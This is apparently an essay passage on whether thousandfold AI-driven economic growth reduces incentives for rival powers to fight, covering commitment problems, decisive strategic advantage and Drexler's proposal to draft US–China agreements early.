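Some goals also have no natural limit. A movement that wanted to convert every person, or fill as many galaxies as possible with its own kind of life, would be closer to the table's linear column. Growth would hardly change its decision, and it should fight whenever it thinks it has better than even odds of winning. Such movements may be rare, but the people who most want unlimited power are probably more likely than others to seek it.

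The argument also gives no protection against someone who is certain to win. The extra log 2 is small but positive, so an actor with a decisive strategic advantage and no concern for others would take everything. Someone who held everything and gave away 1 per cent would lose only about 0.01 on the same scale, and 1 per cent of an economy a thousand times larger is ten times the size of today's whole economy. Even a slightly generous ruler could therefore make everyone rich, though people would still depend on that ruler and on any successor.

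The most serious objection is probably that a last scramble could come before the abundance does. Sharing is attractive only if the other side will share too. Suppose that growth will be a thousandfold, but a country sees a one-in-five chance that its rival will break the agreement and leave it with only what it has today. Fighting would then be worthwhile at up to a 27 per cent risk of losing, compared with 9 per cent if the rival were certain to share. This is the commitment problem again, which abundance eases but does not solve. Leaders may also not believe forecasts of thousandfold growth, while they can already see their rival's data centres.

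Drexler suggests drafting agreements early through unofficial talks, with the concerns of both the American military and the Chinese Communist Party in mind. Governments could then adopt them quickly once progress in AI changed their minds about what was possible. This wouldn't commit anyone in advance, but it would save time in a crisis. Intelsat's members took two years after the American law that launched the project to negotiate even an interim agreement, and in that time a small lead in AI could become too large to bargain over.
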